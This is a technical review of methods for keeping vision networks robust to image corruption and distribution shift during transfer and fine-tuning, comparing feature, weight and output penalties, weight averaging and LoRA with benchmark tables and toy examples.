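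Full fine-tuning did less damage to robustness in detection and segmentation, where the robust ResNets kept an advantage over the ordinary one. The Swin transformer did better still, although it had no special training against corruption. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from a network's architecture is harder to erase because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the architecture. They compared only two types of architecture, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

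With another robust network, smaller learning rates reduced the share of object detection performance lost under corruption. But performance was lower on both clean and corrupted images, so the smaller relative loss was of little use.

### Why feature LwF beat Hints

Feature LwF only has to preserve robustness the network already has, while Hints has to create it in another network from clean images alone. Hints gained an average of only 0.3 points over no transfer.

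Feature LwF works better when the source features are more useful for the new task, which can be estimated from the linear probe's clean accuracy. Where the probe reached only 6%, feature LwF did 0.2 points worse than no transfer. In the four settings where the probe reached 25% or more, feature LwF did 2.4 to 3.9 points better than no transfer. Over all nine settings, the correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from feature LwF is about 0.85.

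BIRD's gain over no transfer varied less, from 2.7 to 5.4 points. It was 3.4 points in the setting where the probe reached 6%. BIRD's classifier doesn't have to rely on the source features, so poor source features do less harm.

### Why matching structure may beat matching values

BIRD and Hints use the same layers of the teacher and the student, so Pogoncheff and Beyeler attribute BIRD's advantage to its loss, which uses CKA to compare the relations between images.

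BIRD probably beat Hints because the Hints regressor is too flexible. It can use only the robust part of the student's features, even if the student's own predictions depend mainly on the rest. CKA's indifference to rotations can't explain the result, because the regressor can undo rotations too.

In a hypothetical example, an image consists of a shape s and a texture t, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Corruption alters the texture but not the shape. The robust teacher has one feature, s, and the ordinary student has two, s and 3t.

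A regressor that copies the student's first feature reproduces the teacher perfectly, so the hint loss is zero and doesn't change the student. CKA between the two networks is only 0.11, because texture (t) dominates the similarities between images in the student. If training shrinks the student's second feature from 3t to 0.5t, CKA rises to 0.97. A corruption that changes t by 1 then moves the student's features by 0.5 instead of 3.

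Even so, the CKA loss can't guarantee robustness. In the example, the head could multiply the shrunken texture feature by six, making the predictions as sensitive to texture as before. Gradient descent makes this less likely because it learns more slowly from features that vary little, but it could still happen if texture helped enough on the clean training images.

In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) found that models with very similar features can behave very differently. Han damaged a language model, then trained it until the CKA similarity between its internal features and the original's was about 0.99. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. Training it to match the original's output probabilities brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, without making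 the features any more similar.

BIRD avoids this failure by also training on the labels, which keeps the student accurate on clean images. But its loss doesn't measure the student's behavior on corrupted images. A high CKA on clean images is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself, and only a test on corrupted images can show whether robustness transferred.

### How fair is the comparison?

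The methods start from different networks. LP, FT, LP-FT and feature LwF adapt the robust source network. According to Pogoncheff and Beyeler's slides, BIRD starts from an ordinary network that already performs well on the target dataset and uses the robust network only as a teacher. Hints probably starts the same way, since its clean accuracy was within 0.4 points of the untransferred network's in every setting.

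BIRD's lead over feature LwF could therefore come partly from its better start on the new task. BIRD also acts on a somewhat earlier layer than the penultimate one used by feature LwF, and the earlier layer's features are probably less specific to the source classes. Applying BIRD's loss to the robust source network would help separate these possible causes. The comparison with Hints has fewer confounds, and it also suggests that extra training on the target images wasn't what made BIRD more robust.

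Pogoncheff and Beyeler reported the best performance each method achieved across the settings they tried, which favours every method to some degree. They tried several penalty strengths for feature LwF and Hints, and three learning rates for feature LwF and the methods without a teacher. They used clean validation images to decide when to stop training, but if they chose the best settings by accuracy on the corrupted test images, someone with only clean data couldn't make the same choice.

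They also used corrupted images to choose the layer for BIRD, scoring several layers by linear-probe accuracy and by how well individual features predicted the class under corruption. This probably made little difference, because layers close to the chosen one worked nearly as well. The best results came from layers between the middle and the end of the network.

The test corruptions resemble those in the source training. For example, speckle noise is similar to the other kinds of noise, and Gaussian blur to the other kinds of blur. Taori and colleagues found that training on one set of corruptions usually gives little protection against others, so the gains could well be smaller for corruptions less like those in the source training.

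All the experiments were small, with images only 32 pixels wide and source networks trained on 10 or 100 classes. They provide little evidence about networks with broad pretraining, whose features might give LP and feature LwF a much better starting point. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also have an interest in BIRD doing well, and no other group seems to have published a replication.

A later version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, extends the comparison to a vision transformer and two more pairs of datasets. Pogoncheff and Beyeler again found BIRD the most robust method in nearly all settings. They also found that training batches of 32 or 64 images gave some benefit, but batches of 128 worked considerably better, presumably because a larger batch better captures the similarities between images.

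In the later version, BIRD still falls short of direct training on corrupted target images. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it recovered 31.8% of the gap between ordinary training and direct training, compared with 13.5% for feature LwF. The abstract's claim that BIRD improves robust accuracy by "up to 18%" over the next-best method probably refers to the difference between these two percentages. In the nine settings above, BIRD's largest lead in accuracy over the next-best method was 2.8 points.

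Software can add blur or noise to any image, so people who expect these corruptions can usually close much more of the gap by training on corrupted target images. Yamada and Otani found that altering the training images during transfer reduced the performance loss under corruption, though they warn that doing this carelessly can lower performance on uncorrupted images in detection and segmentation. Transfer from a robust network makes more sense when the corruption is hard to simulate or the extra training would take too much compute.

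### What makes a good teacher?

A BIRD teacher can be much smaller than its student. Pogoncheff and Beyeler used robust MobileNetV2 teachers with ten student architectures on the same three transfers. Accuracy over all images rose in all 30 cases, but clean accuracy fell in 25. The ResNet-152 student has 25 times as many weights as its teacher. Its accuracy over all images rose from 56.6% to 59.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 24.4% to 29.8% on TinyImageNet with a CIFAR-100 teacher.

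In the main comparison, Pogoncheff and Beyeler found improvements in most of the target classes, including classes that didn't resemble the teacher's. This supports the idea that BIRD transfers a general way of responding to images, not only knowledge of particular objects.

To find out which teachers work best, they trained ResNet-50 students on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with many different teachers, making 432 teacher–student pairs. The teachers had four architectures and varied in how robust their features were. For each pair, the researchers measured three properties of the teacher's features on the student's dataset:

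- **Probing accuracy** is the clean accuracy of a linear probe on the teacher's features.
- **Complementary knowledge** is the share of images that this probe classifies correctly and a probe on the student's own features gets wrong.
- **Robust usefulness** measures how well the teacher's individual features still predict the class when the images are corrupted.

Robust usefulness measures how strongly features correlate with classes on corrupted images. Each feature's score is the 90th percentile of its correlations over the classes, since a feature can be useful for only a few of them. Robust usefulness is the median of these scores over all features.

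A linear model using the three properties explained 73.6% of the variation in the students' robustness on CIFAR-10, 85.5% on CIFAR-100 and 81.8% on TinyImageNet. Robust usefulness was the best single predictor and explained more than half of the variation on each dataset. Pogoncheff and Beyeler therefore recommend choosing a teacher mainly for its robustness, even if its original task has little in common with the student's.

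These percentages may overstate how well the model would predict the success of a new kind of teacher. Many of the 432 pairs share an architecture, and AlexNet teachers, which were much weaker than the others, often failed to help on the harder datasets. The percentages could therefore partly reflect the difference between AlexNet and the newer networks. A stricter test would fit the model on three architectures and predict the results for the fourth.

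In earlier theoretical work, *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs*, Hong, Mao and colleagues (2021) studied students that learn from noisy images by matching the features of a teacher that receives clean ones. They found that success depends on how much the teacher has learned about the clean task, how that knowledge is distributed across its hidden features, and whether the student trains to zero training error. However, their student trains on noisy inputs, which give it direct evidence about corruption that a BIRD student lacks.

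Choosing a teacher by robust usefulness requires labelled images from the new dataset with corruptions added. Anyone who has these images could also train the student on them directly, so the measure is most helpful when many teachers are available and training takes a lot of compute.

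## Which method preserves the robustness of models pretrained on web-scale data?

Linear probing and LoRA, which both leave the pretrained weights frozen, preserve most of the robustness in the main benchmark on this question. Plain fine-tuning loses 38 points of accuracy on shifted data there, and output LwF, which penalizes changes in the old class probabilities, loses 34. But most of that drop comes from the training recipe. With a gentler recipe, plain fine-tuning loses about 5 points.

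### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, measure how much robustness a network keeps when it specialises. They fine-tune it on one variant of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, test it on all the other variants, and repeat this with every variant as the training set. If A⁰ⱼ is the accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning, and Aᵢⱼ the accuracy on j after fine-tuning on variant i, then

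score = average of (Aᵢⱼ − A⁰ⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The score is the change in OOD accuracy, so it doesn't depend on a trend line fitted to other models. However, it leaves out accuracy on the variant used for training. A network that learned nothing would score zero, which is better than any score in the right-hand column below.

The networks in both columns are vision transformers with the same architecture, ViT-B/16. One was pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with heavy image augmentation, and the other on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images.

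| Method | Pretrained on ImageNet-1K | Pretrained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| FT | +1.3 | −38.1 |
| LP | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −37.1 |
| Output LwF | +3.1 | −33.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | not compared here | −3.6 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes weights for moving away from their pretrained values. The penalty is λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ⁰ is its pretrained value, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds small low-rank corrections to them.

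Every method in the table improved the ImageNet-1K network's accuracy on the other variants, and output LwF improved it most. That network was pretrained only on photographs, so training on sketches or renditions could help it on the other variants. The LAION-2B network's pretraining data probably included many drawings, so this training would help it less.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the richest pretraining data led to the worst robustness after fine-tuning. This means the LAION-2B network ended up less robust than networks pretrained on much narrower data, which is a stronger claim than that it had more robustness to lose.

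### Why output LwF barely helped

Output LwF finished 4.2 points ahead of plain FT with the LAION-2B network, but only 1.8 points ahead with the ImageNet-1K one. However, the LAION-2B network lost 38 points under plain FT, and output LwF prevented only a ninth of that loss, whereas EWC prevented two thirds. The LwF penalty still helped, but the damage was far larger than with ImageNet-1K and mostly of a kind that the penalty doesn't prevent.

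A badly chosen head probably didn't cause the damage. The benchmark compares accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so each network must be able to classify the ImageNet classes from the start. Training the head first should therefore help little, and LP-FT beat FT by 1 point in both columns. Kumar and colleagues' theorems don't predict a collapse when fine-tuning starts with a working head, but they assume infinitesimally small training steps.

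The two-number example from earlier shows what larger steps can do. Suppose the network starts with extractor (1, 1) and head 2, which together give the old rule (2, 2). In the new task, the correct answer for the input (1, 0) is 2.2 instead of 2, while the answer for (0, 1) is still 2. We train only on (1, 0), using squared error.

| | b₁ | v | Prediction on (1, 0), truth 2.2 | Prediction on (0, 1), truth 2 |
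|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After training with tiny steps | 1.08 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| After training with learning rate 0.21 | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.20 | 1.72 |

At a learning rate of 0.21, each step overshoots the answer, so the weights bounce from side to side until they settle in a region where the loss is less sharply curved. The network fits its training input perfectly in both cases, but the large steps have made its prediction on the other input worse, even though it started with a good head.

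Both end points give 2.2 on the training input, so an output penalty can't distinguish them. A penalty on the weights can distinguish them because the second is much further from the starting weights. This could plausibly explain EWC's large advantage over output LwF, but the argument comes from a toy network. In a deep network, output LwF also does little to preserve the original outputs on unfamiliar images, as in Li and Hoiem's experiment with handwritten digits.

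### How much of the collapse comes from the recipe?

The learning-rate explanation has been tested most directly. In an appendix, Hwang and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001. This cut the loss for LAION-2B by 87%, from 38.1 points to 4.8, without any penalty, frozen layer or new starting head.

The main table is therefore poor evidence of how much robustness a network has to lose in fine-tuning. It uses a single recipe for all networks, which can suit one and badly damage another. A single recipe also favours methods that restrict changes to the weights, because they are less sensitive to steps that are too large. FT with the gentler recipe scored −4.8, not far behind LoRA's −3.6 in the main comparison.

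This test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the optimiser and how much from the small steps. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every weight. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared the two on seven popular pretrained models. Earlier work had found them about equally good on data similar to ImageNet, but AdamW did clearly better when the new data were far from the pretraining data or the test involved a large shift. The gap was widest for models whose first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the rest. Freezing that layer, which contains under 1% of the weights, made SGD perform as well as AdamW.

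So a training recipe can do severe damage through one small part of a network. Anyone comparing ways to preserve robustness needs to tune the optimiser and learning rate separately for each method and each pretrained network, or at least show that the methods rank the same under a different recipe.

### The size of the fine-tuning set

Hwang and colleagues stress that these losses follow fine-tuning on small datasets. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images and ImageNet-R has 30,000, compared with 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. Each covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the training loss includes all 1,000, every step lowers the scores of the 800 classes that never appear, and accuracy will drop sharply on a test set that contains them. Some of the measured drop could therefore come from forgetting classes rather than from losing robustness to new styles.

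Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet does much less harm. The table below shows Chopra and colleagues' results for a CLIP ViT-B/16, with an average over the four shifted test sets. FLYP fine-tunes both the image and text encoders with CLIP's original objective of matching images to captions.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 | 59.5 |
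| FT | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 | 54.5 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 60.5 |

FT gained 13 points on ImageNet and lost 5 on average under shift. That average hides a gain of almost 9 points on ImageNet-V2 and losses of 12 to 14 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. FLYP gained slightly more on ImageNet and lost nothing on average, so the loss isn't a necessary price of fitting the new task. (Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones also does well, both here and on ImageNet-RIB.)

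The size of the training set can't fully explain why the loss was 5 points in one experiment and 38 in the other. The two experiments also used different pretrained networks, training recipes and test sets, and the 5-point loss is close to what Hwang and colleagues found on small datasets with the gentler recipe.

*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compares small and large training sets more closely. It adapts DINOv3, a recent family of vision transformers that Meta pretrained without labels, to mark the altered parts of a photograph. With a large training set from many sources, full fine-tuning trailed the best LoRA model by only 2.1 points of F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed regions and false alarms. With scarce training data, full fine-tuning collapsed and LoRA did better at every network size. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting to the kinds of manipulation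 in the training set. This is an interpretation, though the LoRA models also held up better when the researchers degraded the test images.

### Does more pretraining make a network more fragile?

Comparing the networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and LAION-2B doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining data, because the first learned from class labels and the second from captions. Their weights and gradients may have quite different scales, so a learning rate that is moderate for one network can be far too high for the other. The improvement with AdamW suggests that this difference in scale matters a great deal.

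Cleaner evidence comes from varying the amount of data while keeping the rest of the pretraining the same. In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues pretrained Google's BiT networks on random fractions of JFT, an internal collection of 300 million labelled images. They then fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 and, at every epoch, recorded its effective robustness, which is how far its OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy would predict.

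Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked partway through and then faded. The peak was higher for larger networks and for those pretrained on more data, though the gain from more data levelled off, which they attribute to the fixed length of their pretraining runs. Networks that started from random weights had no significant peak. An extra stage of training on ImageNet before CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about 1 point, so some of the benefit of broad pretraining was lost before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 began.

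On this evidence, more pretraining gives a network more robustness to lose, but the network doesn't necessarily end up worse than one with less pretraining. Hwang and colleagues' result goes further, though with their main recipe it may largely reflect a mismatch between the recipe and the network. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, did vary the length of pretraining and reports a parallel result in language models. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion words and word fragments did over 2% worse after instruction tuning than a version trained on 2.3 trillion.

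### What fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues found that OOD accuracy was usually still rising as effective robustness fell. The networks were learning the new task, but in a way that increasingly resembled ordinary networks. At its peak, the best BiT network correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, or about a tenth of them. Inspecting the 237 images revealed no pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's errors had become much like those of the ordinary models.

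How much effective robustness remained after fine-tuning depended on the distribution shift. The same fine-tuned BiT network had none on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pretraining helps most with unfamiliar kinds of input.

Andreassen and colleagues also asked whether a text encoder is necessary for high effective robustness. They took a BiT network pretrained on JFT and used it to classify ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's class names to ImageNet's. The network had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. A linear probe on CLIP had no effective robustness, even though probing does not change CLIP's features.

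They then tried to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining by mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 alone, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet images mixed in, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than without them. Starting from the pretrained classification head, with CIFAR-10's classes matched to ImageNet's, also made no significant difference.

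This is evidence against output LwF for preserving effective robustness. A method very similar to joint training, which Li and Hoiem treat as a rough upper bound for LwF, prevented most of the forgetting here without preserving the robustness. But the experiment used a small network pretrained on ImageNet, and its only shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, so it is weaker evidence about shifts to sketches or paintings.

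### How far CLIP's features move

Another possible explanation for the collapse is that fine-tuning rewrites the features of a web-scale network. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured this with CKA, which compares how two networks relate the same images to one another and is 1 when the relations match. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP features and applied it to the adapted networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder".

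| | CKA with original CLIP | Share of the original concepts still active | Variance the dictionary fails to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| FT | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
| FT with a squared feature penalty | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

After plain FT, the old dictionary described the features worse than predicting zero. Morelli and colleagues take this to mean that FT erased about 80% of the concepts. That conclusion may be too strong, because a harmless rotation of the features would also make the old dictionary useless. But a rotation would have left CKA at 1, and it fell to 0.40, so much of the change must be something other than rotation.

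The penalised network's features kept almost exactly their original geometry, yet a third of the concepts active for a typical image had changed. The network could adapt by using the existing features differently. Morelli and colleagues report that this simple penalty, which is close to feature LwF, recovers most of the robustness. Their own method, SAE-FT, instead penalises the network for activating concepts that were inactive in the image's original features. It matches or exceeds the best earlier results on ImageNet and its shifted variants, and it needs the autoencoder only during training.

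Large changes in the features accompany a loss of robustness here, but they don't determine its size. Chopra and colleagues' CLIP network, for example, lost only 5 points under shift after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. Measuring the features also doesn't show why they changed. The experiment with the gentler recipe is better evidence about the cause because it changed the training itself.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rates

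Researchers often give LoRA and full fine-tuning different learning rates, which makes it hard to tell what LoRA itself contributes. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compares the two methods at the same four rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005, with five runs at each. Xia fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 to classify land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) and to identify cat and dog breeds, then measured how much of the network's original ability remained by its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 60.2% before fine-tuning. The table averages over all four rates.

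| New task | Method | Accuracy on the new task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | FT | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.6 | 45.1 |
| Pet breeds | FT | 88.9 | 8.5 |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 70.8 | 58.0 |

LoRA's average on the pets is misleading because at the lowest learning rate it reached only 19% on the new task, and it forgot little because it had learned little. At the highest learning rate, where the comparison is fair, LoRA still wins easily. It reached 91.9% on the pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best setting for FT reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%.

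FT's best setting on the pets dataset used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as in Hwang and colleagues' gentler recipe. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points in their tests but by 55 here, probably mainly because the tests measure different things. Hwang and colleagues test ImageNet classes in new styles, so training on one variant also trains the model on many of the classes in the others. CIFAR-100's classes are mostly unrelated to pets, and zero-shot accuracy on it also requires the image features to stay aligned with the text encoder, which training a separate classifier does nothing to ensure. A low learning rate can therefore preserve a network's accuracy on its own task under distribution shift and still leave the network useless for other tasks.

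### When the web-scale features fall short

More training data doesn't always make full fine-tuning worthwhile. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) fine-tuned a large DINOv3 network on 360,000 real and 360,000 AI-generated images. Training was unstable, and the network didn't get consistently better at spotting fakes from image generators absent from the training data. A linear probe on the frozen network did about as well with far less compute. The training fakes all came from one family of generators, latent diffusion models, so having many of them added little variety.

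On wildlife photographs, by contrast, adapting the extractor helped under shift. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) starts from SigLIP2, a Google network trained on captioned images, and tests it on iWildCam, where it must identify animals in camera-trap pictures from new locations. With the extractor frozen, the OOD F1 score was 11.3 out of 100. Continuing to train the extractor on wildlife images without species labels raised the score to 16.9, and using the images' metadata raised it to 21.4. The gains were about as large with DINOv3 as the starting network.

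A score of 11.3 shows that even web-scale pretraining can produce features poorly suited to a specialised task, which leaves little robustness to preserve. The training objective may also matter, since the extractor here was adapted without task labels, as were Filiot and colleagues' pathology networks.

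## Is it better to hold the weights, the outputs or the features in place?

Holding features in place at several depths of the network has prevented forgetting best so far. Penalizing changes to the weights is second best. Output LwF, which holds the old class probabilities in place, does little better than LP-FT on datasets outside the training sequence. The ranking is less clear for accuracy under distribution shift, where penalizing changes to the features helps, but averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones works about as well.

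### A penalty on the weights

The simplest anchor is L2-SP, a 2018 method whose name refers to the starting point. It minimises

task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ holds the extractor's current weights and θ₀ its pretrained ones. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, and EWC pulls harder on the weights that matter most to the network's predictions.

In the two-number example with extractor (1, 1), L2-SP has the same effect as a feature penalty, because b₁ is the only extractor weight that can change. But in a deep network, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Doubling one linear layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the weights a lot without changing any output.

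Chopra and colleagues measured this distance for CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. Plain fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size and lowered average zero-shot accuracy on eight other datasets by 2 points. PMG-AFT, an adversarial method, moved them by only 13% but lowered accuracy by 14 points. They report a strong correlation between distance and zero-shot accuracy across methods, but most of the methods that moved the weights far also trained on adversarially perturbed images, which could explain their loss of accuracy.

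Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, work out where training ends for a linear extractor with a fixed target. Take one of the main directions in which the training inputs vary, and let s be their total squared size along it. Their formulas imply that the final weights along that direction are a mixture of the pretrained weights and the new task's solution:

| Method | Share of the pretrained weights | Share if s = 10, λ = 1 | Share if s = 0.1, λ = 1 |
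|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| L2-SP | λ / (s + λ) | 9% | 91% |
| Feature penalty | λ / (1 + λ) | 50% | 50% |

L2-SP protects the pretrained weights in directions that the training data barely cover, while the feature penalty treats all covered directions alike. Outside the span of the training data, all three methods keep the pretrained weights exactly. For L2-SP, this follows from the paper's own formula, although the paper describes L2-SP as a blend that lacks this structure. The linear theory therefore gives no clear reason to hold the features in place rather than the weights.

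A small experiment in the same paper favours holding the features in place. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits and was then fine-tuned on coloured digits whose colour nearly always revealed the answer. FT lost 38 points on the original digits, L2-SP lost 14, and a penalty tied to the original network's responses lost 2. All three learned the new task. The gap between L2-SP and the response penalty depends on how strong each penalty was.

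### Averaging the weights after training

Another way to stay near the pretrained weights is to fine-tune without any penalty and then go part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot network, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one, and α is between 0 and 1. The recommended value is α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The average is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two.

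In an earlier example, large training steps moved a network from b₁ = 1.00 and a head of 2.00 to b₁ = 1.28 and a head of 1.72. It then correctly predicted 2.20 on the training input, but predicted 1.72 on the other input, where the answer was 2. Averaging the starting and final weights gives b₁ = 1.14 and a head of 1.86. The predictions become 2.12 and 1.86, so averaging halves the error on the other input and keeps more than half of the improvement on the training input.

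Averaging the weights of two unrelated deep networks usually gives a useless one, because the outputs are not linear in the weights. WiSE-FT can average the pretrained and fine-tuned networks because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Wortsman and colleagues found this experimentally but did not establish why it happens. If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' scores.

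In 2021, WiSE-FT beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. It also made the choice of settings matter less. Wortsman and colleagues had found that small changes to the settings of plain fine-tuning could strongly affect its robustness, and that they could not identify the best settings from accuracy on the target data.

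Model soups, from 2022, average several networks fine-tuned from the same starting point:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ) / m

A soup need not include the pretrained network in its average, so it is tied less closely to the original weights than WiSE-FT is. Model Stock, a 2024 method, does include the pretrained weights.

WiSE-FT users must store two full networks if they want to adjust α later. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights W and training a small linear adapter A after each block. The combined weights are W(I + αA), where I is the identity matrix, so changing α interpolates between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

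Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights partly restores the original features. In the CKA comparison by Morelli and colleagues, WiSE-FT's features had a similarity of 0.83 to those of the original CLIP, compared with 0.40 for plain fine-tuning and 0.67 for averaging the two networks' features directly.

If the zero-shot network is very weak on the new task, moving the fine-tuned weights halfway back to it can hurt performance. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, Morelli and colleagues report an OOD F1 score of 11.0 for zero-shot CLIP, 35.6 for FT and 30.8 for WiSE-FT at α = 0.5. The best α, 0.8, gave 33.1, still below FT. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 beat FT by 6.2 points on the same benchmark. They used a much larger CLIP network, which may have had more useful features for wildlife, but the training recipes also differed.

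### Features at several depths

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti and colleagues propose LDIFS, which stands for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space". Its loss is

task loss + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over the N training images of the new task. Φ joins the activations from five points spread through the network, after scaling each set to length 1, and Φ₀ does the same for the pretrained network. For a CLIP ViT-B/32, Φ contains 192,000 numbers per image. LDIFS differs from feature LwF by using several layers instead of only the penultimate one.

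To measure forgetting on a dataset D, they train a new linear probe on the features before and after fine-tuning and take the difference:

change on D = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before

A negative value means forgetting. Zero-shot accuracy can fall much further than probe accuracy because it also depends on alignment with the text encoder. After FT on EuroSAT's satellite images, zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45, another set of aerial and satellite images, fell by 28 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 2.

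The researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on each of ten datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average change in accuracy on the other datasets. FT started from the zero-shot head, and the other three methods started from a probed head. The last row is a simple average of the paper's results.

| New task | FT | LP-FT | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.76 / −5.72 | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
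| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.30 / −11.12 | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.52 / −5.90 | 98.53 / −0.94 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
| Stanford Cars | 83.48 / −1.56 | 84.95 / −0.63 | 83.87 / +0.47 | 85.26 / −0.18 |
| ImageNet | 82.02 / −1.26 | 82.12 / −0.87 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.21 / +0.35 |
| Average of all ten | 91.9 / −4.4 | 91.6 / −2.6 | 90.7 / +0.3 | 91.7 / +0.9 |

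These figures measure forgetting on other datasets, not OOD accuracy on the new task. They also come from one run per cell, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

Both penalties prevented most of the forgetting. LDIFS reduced performance on the new task by almost nothing, while L2-SP reduced it by about a point. L2-SP's results also depended more on the starting head. When training started from the zero-shot head, its average change on the other datasets was −1.6 instead of +0.3, while LDIFS still averaged +0.5.

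The LDIFS penalty still lets the network learn a lot. A linear probe on the frozen features reached only 65.5% on the house numbers, while LDIFS reached 97.0%. The network evidently learned what it needed to read digits and kept most of what it used for other images.

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with other pretrained networks and measured the change on five datasets. The drop after plain FT was 5.1 points for a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet alone, 2.9 for a CLIP network of about the same size and 2.7 for DINOv2. Within each family, the larger network forgot less. On ImageNet-RIB, the network with the broadest pretraining lost the most, but that benchmark measures a different kind of loss, and its main training recipe was much harsher.

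One can combine weight averaging with a penalty. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to the networks fine-tuned on EuroSAT, the average change on five other datasets went from −4.1 to −0.8 for LP-FT, from −0.9 to +0.1 for L2-SP and from +1.2 to +2.0 for LDIFS. They chose how to mix the weights by validation accuracy on EuroSAT.

### Why the last layer was not enough

LDIFS did clearly worse on EuroSAT when Mukhoti and colleagues penalised changes only in the last layer's features. The earlier layers then moved away from their pretrained behaviour, even though the training images' final features stayed close to the originals.

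The earlier example of a feature c·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) shows how this can happen. When c rose from 1 to 1.25 and a₁ fell from 1 to 0.8, the final feature stayed at 1 on the training input, so a penalty on that feature alone did not increase. But the intermediate value a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ fell from 1 to 0.8, so a penalty that includes it would increase. Holding both values at 1 fixes a₁ and c, and the unseen input then keeps its original feature.

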